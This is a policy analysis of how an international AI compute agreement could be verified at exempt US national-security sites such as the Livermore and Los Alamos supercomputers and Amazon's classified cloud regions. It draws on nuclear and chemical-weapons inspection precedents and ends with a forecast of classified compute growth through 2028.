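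This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also destroys the evidence an inspector would need to confirm that the chips no longer exist. Sierra had 17,280 Nvidia V100 GPUs, each about an eighth as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Together they equalled roughly 2,200 H100s, not much less than Venado. An inspector who later saw a container of metal strips could not match them to serial numbers, or tell whether they came from all 17,280 GPUs or only half of them. The laboratory could have moved the rest to an undeclared building. There is no sign that it did, and the chips were old, but when El Capitan retires, the laboratory will have about 20 times as much AI capacity to account for.

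Shredding drives would not be suspicious. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shredded Alpine's drives even though they held no classified data. The lab's shredder could destroy a drive every ten seconds.

Inspectors could watch the shredding. Livermore could first destroy the flash memory in private, then let an inspector read each processor's serial number before the processor went into the shredder. Shredding Sierra's GPUs at Oak Ridge's speed would have taken 48 hours of continuous work. Whole system boards would probably take longer, but the laboratories dismantle machines slowly anyway. HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) says that Livermore planned to spend the first few months of 2020 taking apart Sequoia, Sierra's predecessor.

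An agreement could also make the host responsible for proving that its chips were destroyed. Any chip whose destruction nobody witnessed would stay on the account and count against the host's cap. Under an exemption of 50,000 H100-equivalents, Livermore could tolerate an unresolved entry of 2,200 for Sierra. An entry of 44,600 for El Capitan would leave almost no room for a successor, so the laboratory would have a strong reason to invite witnesses.

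The same procedure would work in a cloud region, but inspectors would have to repeat it constantly. If Amazon replaced 93,000 H100-equivalents every five years, an average of 1,550 would leave each month. Chips also break, and both kinds of site would have to keep the broken ones until an inspector came.

### Learning what the chips compute

How much inspectors need to know about a site's use depends on the training run they are looking for. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy El Capitan for more than a year, so inspectors could rule it out with even a crude record of how much other work the machine did. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the ban in the strictest draft treaty begins, would take El Capitan 18 hours. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the machine's time in a year. Venado would need 13 days for the same run, so they would have to account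 for more than 96 per cent of its time.

Baker and colleagues describe how such accounting might work. The owner would declare what its chips did. Inspectors would pick random segments of the declared training and repeat them on a separate computer to see if they got about the same result. This computer would be in a "trusted cluster", where the inspectors supply and secure the chips and the host controls what information leaves the room. Sensors attached to the owner's chips would measure power and other physical signals, which should match the declared work.

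The sensors these methods rely on are still imprecise, and a skilled cheater might fabricate a record of training that never took place. Features built into the chips could keep a more exact log, but independent researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken comparable security features. The host would also control the room where the chips ran. Baker and colleagues warn that fixing the flaws might mean replacing millions of chips.

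The weapons laboratories pose an additional difficulty because most of El Capitan's work is simulation. To show that a job was not secret AI training, Livermore might have to let inspectors re-run a program that models a nuclear weapon. It would almost certainly refuse, even if the trusted cluster could output only a yes or no. A cloud region that mainly ran language models could provide more suitable samples, although its customers would have to agree to declare their prompts and data.

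Another approach is to make large training runs impractical rather than try to recognise them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Users could still send questions and receive answers, but training across groups would be very slow because chips in an ordinary training run keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's weights.

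Venado would divide evenly into 20 such groups. If the whole machine produced 127,000 tokens a second, as estimated earlier, each group would produce 6,350, or about 25 kilobytes of text. A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Even if inspectors allowed each group a megabyte a second, 40 times what its text output requires, a single exchange of gradients would take 23 days. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, but they would have to do both to an extreme degree. One group working alone would need 357 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, though it could complete 10^24 FLOP in less than nine months.

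Inspectors would have to enter the site to install and check these limits, but they would not have to see any programs. Large physics simulations also need fast connections between chips, so Los Alamos could divide Venado this way only if it used the machine mainly to run models like o3. Livermore could not divide El Capitan without ruining it for weapons work. A cloud company could more easily set aside divided halls for customers who only wanted to run finished models.

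### Asking the people who work there

A large violation requires many people to take part. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Some of the people involved in a forbidden project might report it or contradict each other in interviews.

The studies disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls them "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because a state could restrict the project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Fewer people would also know about the project if AI systems did more of the engineering.

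That second view seems more realistic for these sites. People at the weapons laboratories and in the classified regions hold clearances, and they risk prison if they give secrets to a foreigner. Many would regard a secret military project as lawful and patriotic. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme under which three people shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch, but such rewards would help here only if the host allowed them, and no government is likely to let a rival pay its weapons scientists.

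The host could instead let staff answer a short list of questions, such as whether any job had used more than 10,000 chips for more than two weeks. A scientist could answer these without discussing weapons. A laboratory has more potential witnesses to a large job than a classified cloud region does, though Amazon's uncleared logistics staff might know that chips were missing from the public business.

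### The exemption for submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards already contain an exemption for military use that is separate from the American exclusion for national security. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement of 1972 lets a state without nuclear weapons take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives. In practice this means fuel for naval reactors. The procedure is:

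1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives with it.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, as far as they can identify them.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
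4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA consents only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and receives no classified knowledge of it. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, the state would declare how many chips were exempt and for how long, and nobody would check what the chips were used for.

As of 2025, no state had completed this procedure. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but dropped the plan. Australia began negotiating an arrangement in 2023 for the submarines it intends to acquire with American and British help. Its partners would deliver the reactors as sealed, welded units with enough highly enriched uranium for the life of the vessel, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or make the fuel itself. Brazil opened talks in 2022 under a similar article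 in its safeguards agreement. It enriches uranium and plans to fuel a reactor of its own design, so the IAEA has to decide where between the enrichment plant and the submarine its normal checks would stop.

A laboratory supercomputer is more like the Australian case, because a supplier delivers it nearly complete and inspectors could count its chips beforehand. Amazon's classified cloud is closer to the Brazilian case, because Amazon designs some of its own chips, installs them itself and would move them into the exempt area in many small batches.

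However, the comparison makes both kinds of computing site look easier to verify than they are. To make a bomb from a submarine's fuel, Australia would have to take the vessel out of service, cut out the reactor and process the uranium, and other countries might notice while this was happening. An exempt chip can do forbidden training without being converted or moved from the cabinet where it does permitted work. Paragraph 14 is therefore a useful model for declaring how much is exempt, but a poor one for preventing misuse.

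### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, including a military one. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

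Once inspectors are inside, the managed access rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The host can restrict chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present, and can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

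The United States accepted this system with limits. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. Critics objected that the convention gives no such right to refuse. The Department of Energy still had to prepare its nuclear sites for possible visits, including plans for what to cover and where inspectors could walk. Nobody has tested these plans in a challenge inspection, because no party has ever requested one.

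Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections of data centres on this model. Random selection would suit a machine with thousands of identical parts, such as El Capitan, which has 11,136 nodes. If 5 per cent of the nodes contained hardware that Livermore had not declared, inspectors who opened 59 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. They could do this with the machine switched off and its storage covered.

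The rules would work much less well for checking how the computers are used. A chemical weapons inspector doesn't need to see what is on the host's computers, but an AI inspector would be there to find that out. Chemicals can also leave traces on walls and in soil, while a finished training run leaves mainly files and logs, which the host could delete. El Capitan could complete six runs of 10^24 FLOP in the 108 hours before the host had to let inspectors in.

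### Who would let inspectors in

Journalists have been allowed into the machine rooms to stand beside Venado and film El Capitan, so the laboratories can evidently hide what matters during a short visit. Hiding it from a rival government's delegation could be harder, because the delegation might bring instruments, come back every few months and compare what it saw each time.

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a device that measured plutonium in a classified weapon component. An "information barrier" hid the measurements and displayed only whether the plutonium met the agreed criteria. The demonstration took place at a time of unusual cooperation and did not lead to routine inspections. But it suggests the laboratory would accept some foreign checks if the result was simple enough.

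Daley's main requirement for monitoring AI is "filterability", which means that the host should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a rival state. Even a series of harmless totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its machines are. If the host releases less information for that reason, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access.

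A cloud campus looks easier to inspect. Its operator is a company, the site has no warheads or plutonium, and outside auditors already visit commercial data centres. The operator could move customers to another part of the region and show inspectors an empty hall. By comparison, stopping El Capitan for a day would cost Livermore about $330,000 to $550,000 in lost machine time, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for its move.

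But an operator that can empty a hall could also cheat by moving a forbidden job out before the inspectors arrived. The customers may be as secretive as the weapons designers, and any of them could object to a visit that Amazon was willing to accept. An empty hall would look like any other, so inspectors would depend on Amazon's records to know whether its chips had been exempt the day before.

The number of visits allowed also matters. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seven visits a year would be plenty for the machine rooms at Los Alamos and Livermore, but if each of Amazon's four classified regions has three zones, seven visits would not cover all twelve.

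### Inspecting only the boundary

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the other parties do not need to see inside a site as long as inspectors control its boundary. Inspectors would count the chips going in and out, measure the electricity and check the cables.

One precedent is the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where American inspectors lived beside the plant from 1988 and checked only vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A GPU fits in a briefcase, so inspectors at the gates of Los Alamos would have to search every car and parcel, including shipments of weapon parts. The laboratory would never agree to that. The inspection boundary would have to be the machine room, where few large items come and go and staff could open each delivery away from the classified equipment.

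At that smaller scale, the idea works reasonably well for verifying size. A hidden expansion of Venado would require bringing chips, power and liquid cooling across the boundary of one room. Inspectors could also check that no cable was fast enough to join Venado to another cluster. El Capitan would be slightly harder to verify because Tuolumne is in the same data centre. If Amazon set aside halls for exempt work, inspectors would have to attend every monthly delivery.

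The reply fails for verifying how an exempt site is used, unless the site is very small. Inspectors who stay outside cannot distinguish a year of weapons simulations from a year of AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classifying work by its power consumption as difficult, although temporary access to the code would help. The other parties would therefore have to assume that the owner could use all the chips for training, and estimate what that would make possible.

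That might be acceptable for Venado if the agreement banned only runs as large as Grok 4's, because Venado would need 18 years to complete one. If the ban started at 10^24 FLOP, a site closed to inspectors could have only about 90 H100-equivalents, so that a forbidden run there would take at least a year. Los Alamos would then have to let inspectors check how it used Venado or give up 96 per cent of the machine's GPUs.

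## Which is likelier to grow?

Classified commercial clouds are more likely to grow than the weapons laboratories' own supercomputers. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans for 100,000 GPUs for classified US government work, and fewer than a fifth of those GPUs would match the AI computing of Venado and El Capitan combined. The laboratories are also buying new machines, but they have far less money and electricity, and each purchase takes years. The Department of Energy is also bringing in companies to help pay for supercomputers at its other laboratories and to build data centres on its land. These shared sites could be the hardest to fit into an exemption, because a site's owner and location wouldn't show whose computing was done there.

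### What Amazon has announced

On 24 November 2025, Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government and start building in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies*, 2025). By late November 2026, it did not appear to have named a site or announced that work had begun. It may have started without an announcement, since it has good reason to keep the location of a Top Secret data centre private.

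Amazon can start large commercial projects quickly. Its plans for a $7 billion campus in Wheatfield, Indiana, emerged in June 2026, and it had broken ground by November, as Butler (2026) reported in *Amazon AWS Breaks Ground On $7BN Data Center In Indiana*. The campus could have nine buildings and will take several years to complete. No public information connects it with the government plan, but a government campus that broke ground at the end of 2026 could take just as long.

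The August announcement gave the first public figure for classified work alone. Amazon says the 100,000 GPUs will handle work at Impact Level 6 and above, meaning Secret or higher. It did not say when they would be delivered, which GPUs they would be, or whether they were part of the $50 billion plan. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (2026) lists three types for Amazon's wider purchases: Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. Blackwell Ultra, the oldest, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s. Working together, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. If they were as efficient as Colossus 2's hardware and cooling added a fifth to their power use, they would need about 250 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the planned 1.3 gigawatts.

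Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud services, so classified clouds could grow even if Amazon's plan stalled. These companies' plans are harder to measure because they mostly announce spending for the whole company.

### Money

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center*). That is about $600 million a day, which is the price of El Capitan. Most of the money will go to commercial data centres and other parts of the business, but Amazon can move some of it to government work without a vote in Congress.

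Amazon can also divert chips to its classified clouds from the rest of its business. It plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs across its business in 2027 and 2028, on top of more than a million that it began adding in 2026. If the intelligence agencies wanted twice as many classified GPUs as Amazon has announced, the company could supply them by diverting 5% of those 2 million, provided it had approved buildings and enough power.

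The laboratories depend on annual budgets. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) requests $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal year 2027, 29 per cent more than Congress enacted for 2026. The part for weapons research and engineering, which includes supercomputing, would rise by 38 per cent to $4.57 billion. But Livermore's funding for Advanced Simulation and Computing, the programme behind El Capitan, would fall. The department's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists $297 million for 2025, $238 million for 2026 and $233 million in the 2027 request. At the 2027 level, Livermore would need more than two and a half years of this funding to buy another El Capitan, even if it spent all of it on hardware.

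This fall may only mean that Livermore has finished paying for El Capitan and that NNSA is now spending more at Los Alamos, which is getting the next two machines, so it doesn't show that NNSA is losing interest in computing. But supercomputers have to compete for money with expensive weapons programmes. NNSA is modernising seven warheads at once and aims to make 80 plutonium pits a year. After the large increase in 2027, the Department of Energy expects its weapons budget to grow by only about 2 per cent a year through 2031.

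Congress also has to agree to the 2027 increase. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes that some members have raised the proposed increases as an oversight issue. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* lists $115 million that Congress already provided in a 2025 law to speed up nuclear security work with AI, which is less than a fifth of what El Capitan cost.

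Laboratories may still get more computing for their money by owning machines. El Capitan cost about $13,500 per H100-equivalent. Amazon's plan would cost up to $54,000 per H100-equivalent, or $33,000 if its hardware is as efficient as Colossus 2's. The comparison is unfair to Amazon, because its $50 billion figure is an upper limit and includes new buildings, whereas El Capitan went into a building that Livermore already had. A laboratory that keeps a machine busy for years may well save money by owning it, but it must pay most of the price upfront, while an agency can rent a few servers this year and more the next.

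### Power, space and time

In January 2026, the machine room at Los Alamos had space for only two more supercomputers, and Mission and Vision would fill it. After that, the laboratory would have to retire an old machine, build another room or put the next supercomputer somewhere else.

Electricity is also limited. NNSA has proposed a third transmission line to Los Alamos because it expected demand to exceed what the two existing lines could reliably carry by about 2027, when Mission is due. The supercomputers share that supply with the rest of the laboratory, including its plutonium work. Cooling also takes water, which is scarce in northern New Mexico, and the laboratory already uses treated wastewater for some of its cooling.

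Livermore has more room to grow. Before El Capitan arrived, the laboratory raised the power supply to its main computing building from 45 to 85 megawatts. If the hardware were as efficient as Colossus 2's, 85 megawatts would support about 84,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling, almost twice El Capitan's capacity. Newer chips will do more computing with the same electricity, but cloud companies can buy them too.

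The laboratories also replace their machines slowly. Supercomputers are supposed to last three to five years, but Livermore ran Sierra for about seven before El Capitan replaced it. El Capitan had about 20 times Sierra's AI capacity, but the largest commercial sites have been growing fast enough to make the same jump in about two and a half years. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether classified cloud regions have grown as fast, but they can add chips every month instead of waiting for one big delivery.

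Missing out on funding in one year's budget can delay a laboratory project even longer. Sandia plans a new clean room to make radiation-resistant chips for nuclear weapons. Congress authorised the project for fiscal year 2026 but did not fund it. The Department of Energy now expects to finish it in early fiscal year 2034, two years later than planned. Installing a supercomputer in an existing room is much easier than building a clean room, but a laboratory that needs a new computing building would face the same yearly budget process.

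### Why the laboratories will keep buying

NNSA has a good technical reason to own supercomputers. Weapons simulations need fast access to memory and often 64-bit arithmetic, while cloud companies mainly buy chips for AI. Galen Shipman, who leads the design of advanced systems at Los Alamos, told NNSA that working on "unmet needs" such as memory bandwidth had greatly improved performance on the laboratory's hardest programs. The laboratory works with Nvidia on processors years before it buys them, and an ordinary cloud customer has much less influence over their design.

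Ownership also protects a laboratory from a cloud company that changes its prices or terms, but it gives less protection from a model developer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms for using a model, and Los Alamos could have a similar dispute with OpenAI even though the laboratory owns Venado. To avoid both problems, a laboratory would need its own machine and a model that was either open-weight or trained by the laboratory itself.

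Heavy demand for o3 among Venado's users is another reason to expect more computing at the laboratories. But NNSA could meet some of that demand in its new cloud environment with Amazon. That environment also weakens the old argument that the government would always keep weapons data on its own machines. The laboratories will probably keep running the big simulations themselves and rent more of their everyday AI computing.

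They will also keep buying smaller clusters. Lynx, a Livermore system that went into production in June 2026, is part of an NNSA programme called Commodity Technology Systems 2 (Jamison 2026, *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*). These clusters add capacity for ordinary simulation but little for AI.

### What could slow the clouds

The intelligence agencies have been slow to move to the cloud, despite their long relationship with Amazon. Twelve years after the first Top Secret region opened, many of their programs have yet to migrate, and the cost of moving has kept some on the agencies' own systems, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (2026). In June 2026, Amazon offered the agencies up to $1 billion in credits to help with that cost. They can use the credits under their existing contract until October 2030 (GovCon Wire,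 2026).

Amazon's offer can support either prediction. A company that has to pay its customers to move does not have more demand than it can handle, at least for conventional computing. But Amazon must expect to earn the money back, and an agency that has moved its data would have to pay to move it out again. Agencies that saw little benefit in moving older programs may also move in order to use language models, because the models and the chips to run them would already be in the cloud.

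Amazon is also trying to attract defence contractors, which it says have generally had to build and maintain their own systems for classified programmes. Its Secret Cloud for Industry offers them "their own tenancy" inside the Secret region, in the words of an Amazon executive quoted by MeriTalk, with up to $20 million in credits over three years. If many accept, the United States would have fewer small classified sites to declare, but more of its secret computing would be in a region that private firms share with the government.

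Local opposition may be a bigger obstacle to new construction. Loudoun County, Virginia, where Amazon opened its first cloud data centres in 2006, scheduled a vote for 17 November 2026 on a one-year pause in data-centre development. A state senator had proposed a three-year pause for all of Virginia. In October, Amazon promised $1 billion over five years to communities that host its data centres (CBS News, *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns*, 2026).

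These disputes concern data centres in general. A local pause would not remove chips from existing classified regions, and Amazon could still replace old chips there with faster ones or build in another state. Haranas reports that 45 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity is on the way, and the government's planned 1.3 gigawatts is only about 3 per cent of that. Companies that cannot get permission from a county might look for federal land, where local planning rules have less force.

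### Supercomputers that companies help to pay for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on the same day that Amazon announced its $50 billion plan. The mission is meant to connect the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, with their supercomputers, experiments and data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. For 2027, the department wants $1.2 billion for the office in charge of the mission, using unspent money from an earlier infrastructure law.

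Little of that money would go to the weapons laboratories' machines, because it would support AI supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which are not weapons laboratories. Nuclear Engineering International counts seven such machines. NVIDIA also counts seven new systems, but at Argonne and Los Alamos, so the lists overlap and adding them would count some machines twice. The department says the money would pay to operate the new machines and upgrade the buildings for them. This is consistent with companies paying for much of the hardware.

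Solstice, at Argonne, is the largest of these projects. NVIDIA is building it with Oracle and the department, and it will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the same number as in Amazon's plan for classified work. Each Blackwell GPU is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so Solstice would have about five times El Capitan's AI capacity. NVIDIA says Solstice will support work on security as well as science and energy. A smaller machine called Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, was due at Argonne in 2026, and a network will link the two.

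The department announced Lux at Oak Ridge in October 2025. It said it would host the machine, AMD and its partners would supply the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing. In June 2026, Jamison still described Lux and a second machine, Discovery, as systems the partners were developing.

The table compares these machines with other mixed arrangements. A machine marked "None announced" could still take on classified work later, as Venado and El Capitan did after starting out unclassified.

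| Site | Who provides what | Users | Classified work | Status in late 2026 | Test it makes hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne | The laboratory hosts it; Oracle and Nvidia are partners; the owner of the chips is unclear | Researchers in science, energy and security; any company share is unclear | None announced | Planned | Fencing off |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | The laboratory hosts it; companies supply hardware and capital | The government and the companies | None announced | In development as of June | Fencing off |
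| Company data centres on federal land | The government leases the land; a company builds, owns and runs the site | The company's customers | Possible but not required | Planned | Verification |
| Los Alamos and University of Michigan site | The partners plan separate facilities | The laboratory and the university | Possible | Planned | Declaration |
| Amazon's AI Factories | The customer provides the data centre; Amazon supplies the AI systems | One government or company | Offered at every level | On offer | Declaration, when the host is another country |

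Shared supercomputers would be hard to restrict to exempt work because companies could have a right to use them. Suppose an agreement exempted Solstice for national security research, and Oracle could sell some of the machine's time. A developer might rent that time for a training run that the agreement prohibited in an ordinary data centre. The laboratory could prevent this by recording every large job and its customer, but Oracle might regard the record as a trade secret.

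These machines would be easier to declare than a cloud region, at least at first. Solstice's location and GPU count are published, and if it does open research, its users will include many people without clearances. That would change if the department moved it to a classified network, as NNSA did with Venado. The government would then have more than 200,000 additional H100-equivalents in classified use without buying more chips. An exemption capped at 50,000, like the one considered earlier, would cover less than a quarter of the machine.

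### Company data centres on federal land

In April 2025, the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites where companies might build AI data centres, including Los Alamos and Sandia. In July it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as the first four. It hoped to have data centres operating by the end of 2027. In October 2025, the Air Force also offered land on five of its bases.

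The companies would not have to do any government work on the bases. They want land and a quick connection to electricity, and most of their customers could be ordinary businesses. An agreement that exempted "computing on military bases" would therefore exempt some commercial data centres, and other companies would have a strong reason to lease land on bases too.

Verification would be harder even if the agreement did not exempt these data centres. Savannah River handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons, and NNSA plans to make plutonium pits there. Inspectors entitled to count a company's chips might have to cross a guarded weapons site to reach them. The government could put the data centre outside the inner fence with its own entrance, which would be cheap during construction but expensive afterwards.

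Amazon offers the reverse arrangement, installing its equipment in a customer's own data centre. It calls these installations AI Factories and says governments can use them for work up to Top Secret. An installation used by a single American agency would be easier to declare than a share of a cloud region, because the chips would stay in one building and serve one customer.

The same arrangement could cause disputes abroad. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon is building an "AI Zone" with up to 150,000 AI chips in a data centre owned by Humain, a Saudi company. Amazon does not describe the zone as classified. But if an allied government used a similar zone for secret work, that government and the United States might each claim that the other should declare the chips.

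### A Los Alamos site in Michigan

Los Alamos may also expand outside New Mexico. In December 2024, the laboratory and the University of Michigan announced plans for a $1.25 billion computing site. The university has since sought to build it in Ypsilanti Township, with one facility for the laboratory and a smaller one for itself. Local officials and residents have opposed the project, and no part of it appears to have opened by late 2026.

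For an agreement, the main question is whether the laboratory would connect its facility to a classified network. The site's national security purpose does not answer this, because such research can also be unclassified. If Los Alamos did classified work there, an exemption for "Los Alamos National Laboratory" would cover a building more than 2,000 kilometres away, beside a university facility that the agreement would presumably still limit.

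A declaration would have to treat the two facilities separately, state who owned the chips in each, and cover any network between them. Separate buildings would help, and the laboratory's machines might be no harder to count than Venado. The task would be harder if researchers could move jobs between the facilities, because an exempt job could then run on the university's machines, or a university job on the exempt ones.

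### A forecast to the end of 2028

As of late November 2026, there is about an 85 per cent chance that classified commercial clouds will have more AI computing at the end of 2028 than the weapons laboratories' own classified machines. This estimate assumes that no agreement or law has limited AI computing in the United States by then. The comparison is in H100-equivalents and excludes Amazon's unclassified government cloud and machines such as Solstice.

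The forecast could hold even if Amazon delivered only part of what it has announced. If Mission had three times El Capitan's AI capacity, the laboratories would have about 181,000 H100-equivalents on classified networks. Amazon could pass that by installing 73,000 of its planned 100,000 GPUs, even if its existing regions and all its competitors had none. The biggest doubt is whether Amazon will install them in time, because it has not given a date.

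The announcement of a chip count that puts Mission far above three times El Capitan's capacity would be strong evidence against the forecast, as would the announcement of a delay that pushes most of Amazon's classified GPUs beyond 2028. A serious leak from a classified region could persuade agencies to buy their own machines, though they would need time to find money and electricity. If the Department of Energy took over Solstice for secret work, the government would have a very large classified machine of its own, but at Argonne instead of a weapons laboratory.

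Growth at the mixed sites is harder to predict because most are still only planned. By the end of 2028, the largest AI machine at any national laboratory will more likely than not be one that companies helped pay for. Solstice alone would make this true, unless Mission or Vision is much larger than El Capitan. It is much less certain that any of these shared machines will do classified work by then.

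An AI agreement could itself affect which kind of site grows more. If it exempted only government-owned computers, agencies would have a reason to buy computers instead of renting them. They might not have to move the machines. Amazon could sell the government the chips in a classified data hall and continue to run them under contract, much as Triad runs Venado.
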